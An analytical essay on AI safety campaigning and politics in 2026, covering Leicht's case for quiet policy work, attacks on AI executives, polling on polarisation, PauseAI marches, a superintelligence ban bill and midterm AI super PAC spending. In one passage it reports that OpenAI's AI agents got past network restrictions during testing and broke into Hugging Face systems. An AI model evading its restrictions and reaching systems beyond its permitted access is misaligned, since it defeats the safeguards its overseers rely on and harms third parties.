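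Leicht accepts that moderates can gain if the public sees them as clearly distinct from the radicals. He thinks a movement set up by the safety field's own funders could not meet this condition. In his March essay he adds that the effect also requires moderates who want a milder version of what the radicals want, and he could find none in Congress. Deseret News (2026) reported that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, had called a data centre moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an advantage. Leicht expected others to condemn the pause because this would be an easy way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to technology.

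By September he was no longer right about Congress. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were pursuing a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The plan is a moderate version of what campaigners want, but it is harder to credit them for it. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also said that "we must slow down development", and said that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him.

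### Violence

Even Cathy Rogers, who thinks radicals can be useful, says violence can bring a whole movement down. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat, purportedly from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days they also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

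The man arrested for the first attack had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over a couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The group forbids its members to do anything illegal, and nothing in these reports suggests that it encouraged him. But opponents can now cite his messages to link peaceful campaigners with arson, and they may also link expert groups that use the same vocabulary.

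*The AI safety movement needs normies* draws the opposite lesson. Many social media users with no interest in AI safety cheered the attack, which suggests that anger at AI executives extends well beyond the movement. Political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. Climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested whether people who might turn violent would take up political organising instead. If talk of extinction does lead a few people to violence, campaigners could remove only part of the danger by saying less about it, because AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have issued the same warnings.

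### Keeping AI out of the spotlight

In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht extends his argument from movements to public attention. He thinks that when voters care more about AI, politicians will attach it to whatever they were already fighting about, whereas campaigners assume politicians will pay more attention to what voters think about AI. Sanders turns AI into a fight against corporate power, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, turns it into one against big technology companies. AI policy then depends on how voters feel about the economy or the country, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* similarly predicts that most people who regulate or protest against AI from now on will care about how it affects agendas they already had.

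Leicht thinks public attention is useful for blocking a law, because people can oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons. He also thinks large-scale redistribution of income would be impossible without such attention. But he thinks it works badly where a slightly wrong law is worse than none, and he puts AI safety rules and treaties in that category. For instance, a heavy-handed law might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders would know less about them.

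He therefore proposes combining narrow campaigns with quiet negotiation. Each campaign group would speak for a real constituency on an issue it cares about, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder for other causes to capture, and if one behaves badly, it does less damage to safety organisations. Specialists would negotiate the technical questions out of public view, and donors on both sides would use their political spending to keep politicians from turning those questions into a fight.

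Leicht would give policymakers until at least the next presidential election to work on AI policy in relative quiet, which he describes as delaying the public's say rather than denying it. He says the democratic objection to this keeps him up at night, but he answers that voters elect representatives to work things out and can judge them on the result.

That is a fair description of representative government, where deliberating without much publicity is part of a representative's job. But his proposal also has donors agreeing to keep a subject off the agenda, which means they decide what voters get to hear about. And a delay does little harm only if nothing irreversible happens before the election, which people worried about existential risk doubt. Cathy Rogers also rejects the premise that the public would get in the way. She thinks technical and policy people underestimate how well ordinary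 people can understand complex subjects, and calls some of them "very rude and dismissive" about public involvement.

In practice, Leicht's strategy also depends partly on the public campaigning he wants to discourage. He tells AI companies to compromise now because populists will otherwise impose something worse later, but that threat frightens companies only if somebody can carry it out. He partly concedes this when he says that companies which oppose every rule give advocates good reason to go to the public.

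### Will AI go the way of climate change?

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". In the late 1990s, roughly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, the gap was more than 30 percentage points. The two parties' leaders had taken opposite sides during that time, so blaming the activists alone would be too simple.

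American voters have not divided nearly that much over AI. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that in the Annenberg survey, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate it, though the share was much higher among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (53%). In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. Party loyalty does seem to affect whom people trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, probably because Trump now runs the government.

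Neither party has a settled advantage on AI yet. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

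Party leaders are further apart on AI than their voters. Trump dismisses the warnings and wants to beat China, while congressional Democrats call for urgent action without agreeing on what it should be. If voters follow their leaders, as they did on climate, AI could polarise even without a mass campaign. Campaigners can still make polarisation more likely by relying on champions from one side. Even a champion from each side may not be enough. Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the data centre bill, but Leicht notes that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made almost no progress because moderates distrust anything that both fringes like.

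Whether a campaign sets policy back may depend most on what it demands. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Fox News found a similar divide over working with other governments on AI regulation, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanting the United States to act alone. A domestic safety law therefore has a better chance of keeping support in both parties than the international treaty that PauseAI's plan depends on.

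## What have public campaigns and quiet policy work achieved so far?

Quiet policy work has produced most of the AI safety rules that governments have adopted, although politicians have since cancelled or delayed some of them. Public pressure has mostly blocked proposals. It helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and dozens of local votes went against data centres in 2026. It has not yet produced a national AI safety law, and much of the pressure came from people with concerns other than existential risk.

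### Rules that insiders wrote

Transformer credits quiet policy work with three main results in government. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety tests to the government. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading AI companies to test new models, and other countries founded similar institutes. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires transparency and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had pushed for both.

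Donald Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office. He could do this alone because Congress had never put its contents into law. The EU has also retreated, but less on the rules that matter most for existential risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The British institute has survived, but Britain still had no new AI safety law in February 2026, and PauseAI (2026) complained that the government had not even opened a consultation.

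Quiet work probably doesn't deserve all the credit for these results. The executive order and the British institute both appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release and months after the open letter calling for a pause put AI risk in the news. Insiders supplied the details, but politicians may have asked for them because the public was alarmed.

More recent quiet policy work went badly. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have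 overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Leicht wants specialists to settle such questions out of public view, but here it took publicity to get a promise of better wording. This only partly answers his argument, because the critics were safety advocates who could read a bill closely, and protesters might have missed the same faults. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules, so independent experts working in private might have written something stricter.

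### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. This is the clearest case of public opinion changing federal AI policy. According to Leicht, the opposition reached senators mainly through Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist with a large following on the populist right, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Democrats opposed the moratorium too. Senator Chris Murphy explained the vote by saying that people want AI "but they want to be protected from abuse" (Semafor, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

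PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht writes that its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. He thinks the moratorium's supporters could otherwise have dismissed the opposition as the work of an organised safety movement. But senators listened to Bannon's followers even though he is a professional political organiser. The episode suggests that it matters who does the organising, since Republican senators had more reason to fear Bannon's audience than PauseAI's members.

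The margin probably exaggerates how many senators changed their minds, since a senator gains little by voting with the losing side once the result is clear. The victory was also incomplete. Semafor reported later in 2025 that the ban was back and that Republicans were openly split over it. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. A president cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of losing money may stop some states from passing new ones. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) therefore overstate the order's effect when they write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it "neutered" the states.

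### How many people march

According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them was Joseph Miller, who now runs the group.

Estimates for the London march of 28 February 2026 range from 300 to thousands. PauseAI counted more than 300 on the day, and PauseAI UK later wrote "around 300". Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) put the crowd at up to 500, while a volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). The organisers' figure is the most believable because it is the lowest, and organisers usually want a crowd to look big. The volunteer's figure was probably an impression from inside the crowd. The Intelligibberish article also described plans for a march in San Francisco on 21 March against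 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but it was written before the event, so it gives no turnout.

PauseAI marched in London again on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a turnout of around 1,000 for what PauseAI called its largest rally. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The risk of human extinction") reports that hundreds marched. Both could be roughly right if the crowd was a little under 1,000. PauseAI had supplied only about half of the February marchers, so even 500 people in November would mean it had more than tripled its own turnout. The protesters Anadolu interviewed were worried about extinction, and one, Chris, wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

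Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street, according to Mills. We can't add this crowd to PauseAI's to measure support for a pause, because Pull the Plug's complaints in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* are about misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and the group asks for regulation and democratic oversight. PauseAI and Pull the Plug had marched together in February. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the marchers "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

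News events probably brought in more new supporters in the autumn than campaigning did. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got past network restrictions during testing and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. Miller said support had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

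PauseAI UK was ready for the surge in that frightened people had something to join. But if at least 20,000 people signed up, at most one in twenty marched in November, even by the higher turnout estimate. Many of those who signed up may live far from London.

The marches have not yet won what they asked for. In February PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly. The only example it could give was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said before the march that he would support one in principle. PauseAI UK also lobbies politicians, and has had more success in getting their attention. It persuaded 63 British politicians to sign an open letter. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, spoke at one of its conferences and argued that the EU could extend its code of practice to models that companies use only internally.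 Several attendees have since met their own representatives.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

PauseAI's central demand has reached Congress in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. Besides imposing the ban and the pause, the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), states the main objection to that provision in its title.

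The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then. Reason reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower measure that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they do not agree on a pause, and Trump could veto one.

It is hard to say how much public pressure contributed to the bill. Sanders's February meeting with MIRI's leaders looks more like private persuasion. He and Casar also introduced the bill the same month Coxon resigned, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. Campaigners may have helped by making a pause a familiar idea, but nobody has shown that they caused the bill.

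### Money in the midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether politicians could lose their seats over AI. Most of the money came from super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the three main camps in detail.

Leading the Future, which represented the industry, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife Anna.

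Public First wanted binding safety rules and supported candidates from both parties. People often call it Anthropic-funded. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated non-profit but has stipulated that such money must not be spent on elections. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave directly to the super PACs.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together followed a populist strategy, using public pressure and presenting ordinary people as wronged by a powerful elite of AI companies and their allies. Teachers' and professors' unions and people in the AI industry funded Guardrails Alliance, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups object mainly to who controls AI. They wanted to make the industry's money so unpopular that candidates would refuse it.

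Published totals for this spending differ by a factor of five, mostly because they include different things. The two highest are in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
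| Gage | $72.3 million | AI super PACs up to 6 November, including the populist groups |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |
| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

White puts the cryptocurrency share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This agrees with Stan's figure of $79 million, which came from White's tracker. Gage used a different tracker, run by Transformer. The remaining gap may come from how each tracker classifies groups and from late filings. In the South Carolina Senate race, for instance, federal records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network when press reports already put the figure at $4.8 million.

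By Gage's figures, the industry's side spent $27.9 million and its opponents spent $44.4 million, so the industry's defeats were not a case of unpaid volunteers beating corporate money. Public First in particular spent large donations, some from people at an AI company, which is very different from mass campaigning.

### Who won

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending at $21.3 million, while Rogelberg (2026) gives $27 million, which may include allied groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to rebuff both AI companies. Leading the Future defeated its main target but did not get a friendlier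 member of Congress.

After that, both networks became cautious. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent money on three competitive races and was on the losing side in all of them, including the South Carolina Senate race, where Annie Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The group finished with more than $20 million unspent.

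The populists had the best record. Every candidate they targeted in the general election lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in total, nine of them Republicans.

That matters because Democrats did extremely well nationwide, winning both chambers of Congress. The morning after the election, Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Two days later, Gage put the House gains at more than 40. A group that opposed vulnerable Republicans in such a year would have looked successful whatever it said about AI. The wave can't directly explain the tenth defeat, of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, but one race is weak evidence of the group's influence.

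Public First's results support the same explanation. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who had written California's best-known AI safety bills. Four of its Republicans lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had rewarded candidates for their positions on AI safety, the Republicans should have done better. In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, who had said that AI development must slow down but also had about $1 million of support from a pro-AI group, lost his Senate race.

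Still, AI may have contributed to the wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown built his campaign against Husted around data centres and rising electricity prices (*Hated big tech*, Il Foglio, 2026), and he won although the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him. But Brown ran in a good year for his party, so we can't tell how many votes the issue gained him.

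### Votes about data centres

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on data centres directly and no candidate's party was involved. Gage reports that 40 of 41 measures in ten states went against the industry, with almost 20 of them in Ohio. Some imposed a moratorium or a ban, while the one in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so these places are not a random sample of America, but 40 out of 41 is still remarkable. Republicans also courted voters who opposed data centres. Tom Tiffany, the party's candidate for governor of Wisconsin, promised in an advertisement to protect farms from "the bulldozers of big data".

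This is the strongest evidence that public pressure can restrain the AI industry, but it is weak evidence that voters want a pause because of existential risk. Opposition to data centres had been winning votes for a year before the midterms. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* describes how Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates in New Jersey in 2025, and how Democrats took 60% of the vote in two Georgia utility races after attacking "sweetheart deals" for technology companies. These campaigns came well before the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026, so those events can't have started the anger. And when a town rejects a data centre, the developer may build it in another town, which would slow AI development only a little.

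In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A few months earlier, only 6% had put AI among their top two issues. The alarming news in between may explain some of the difference, but the questions were also very different. Voters in the exit poll could call any number of things a major factor. The question also combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those afraid of extinction.
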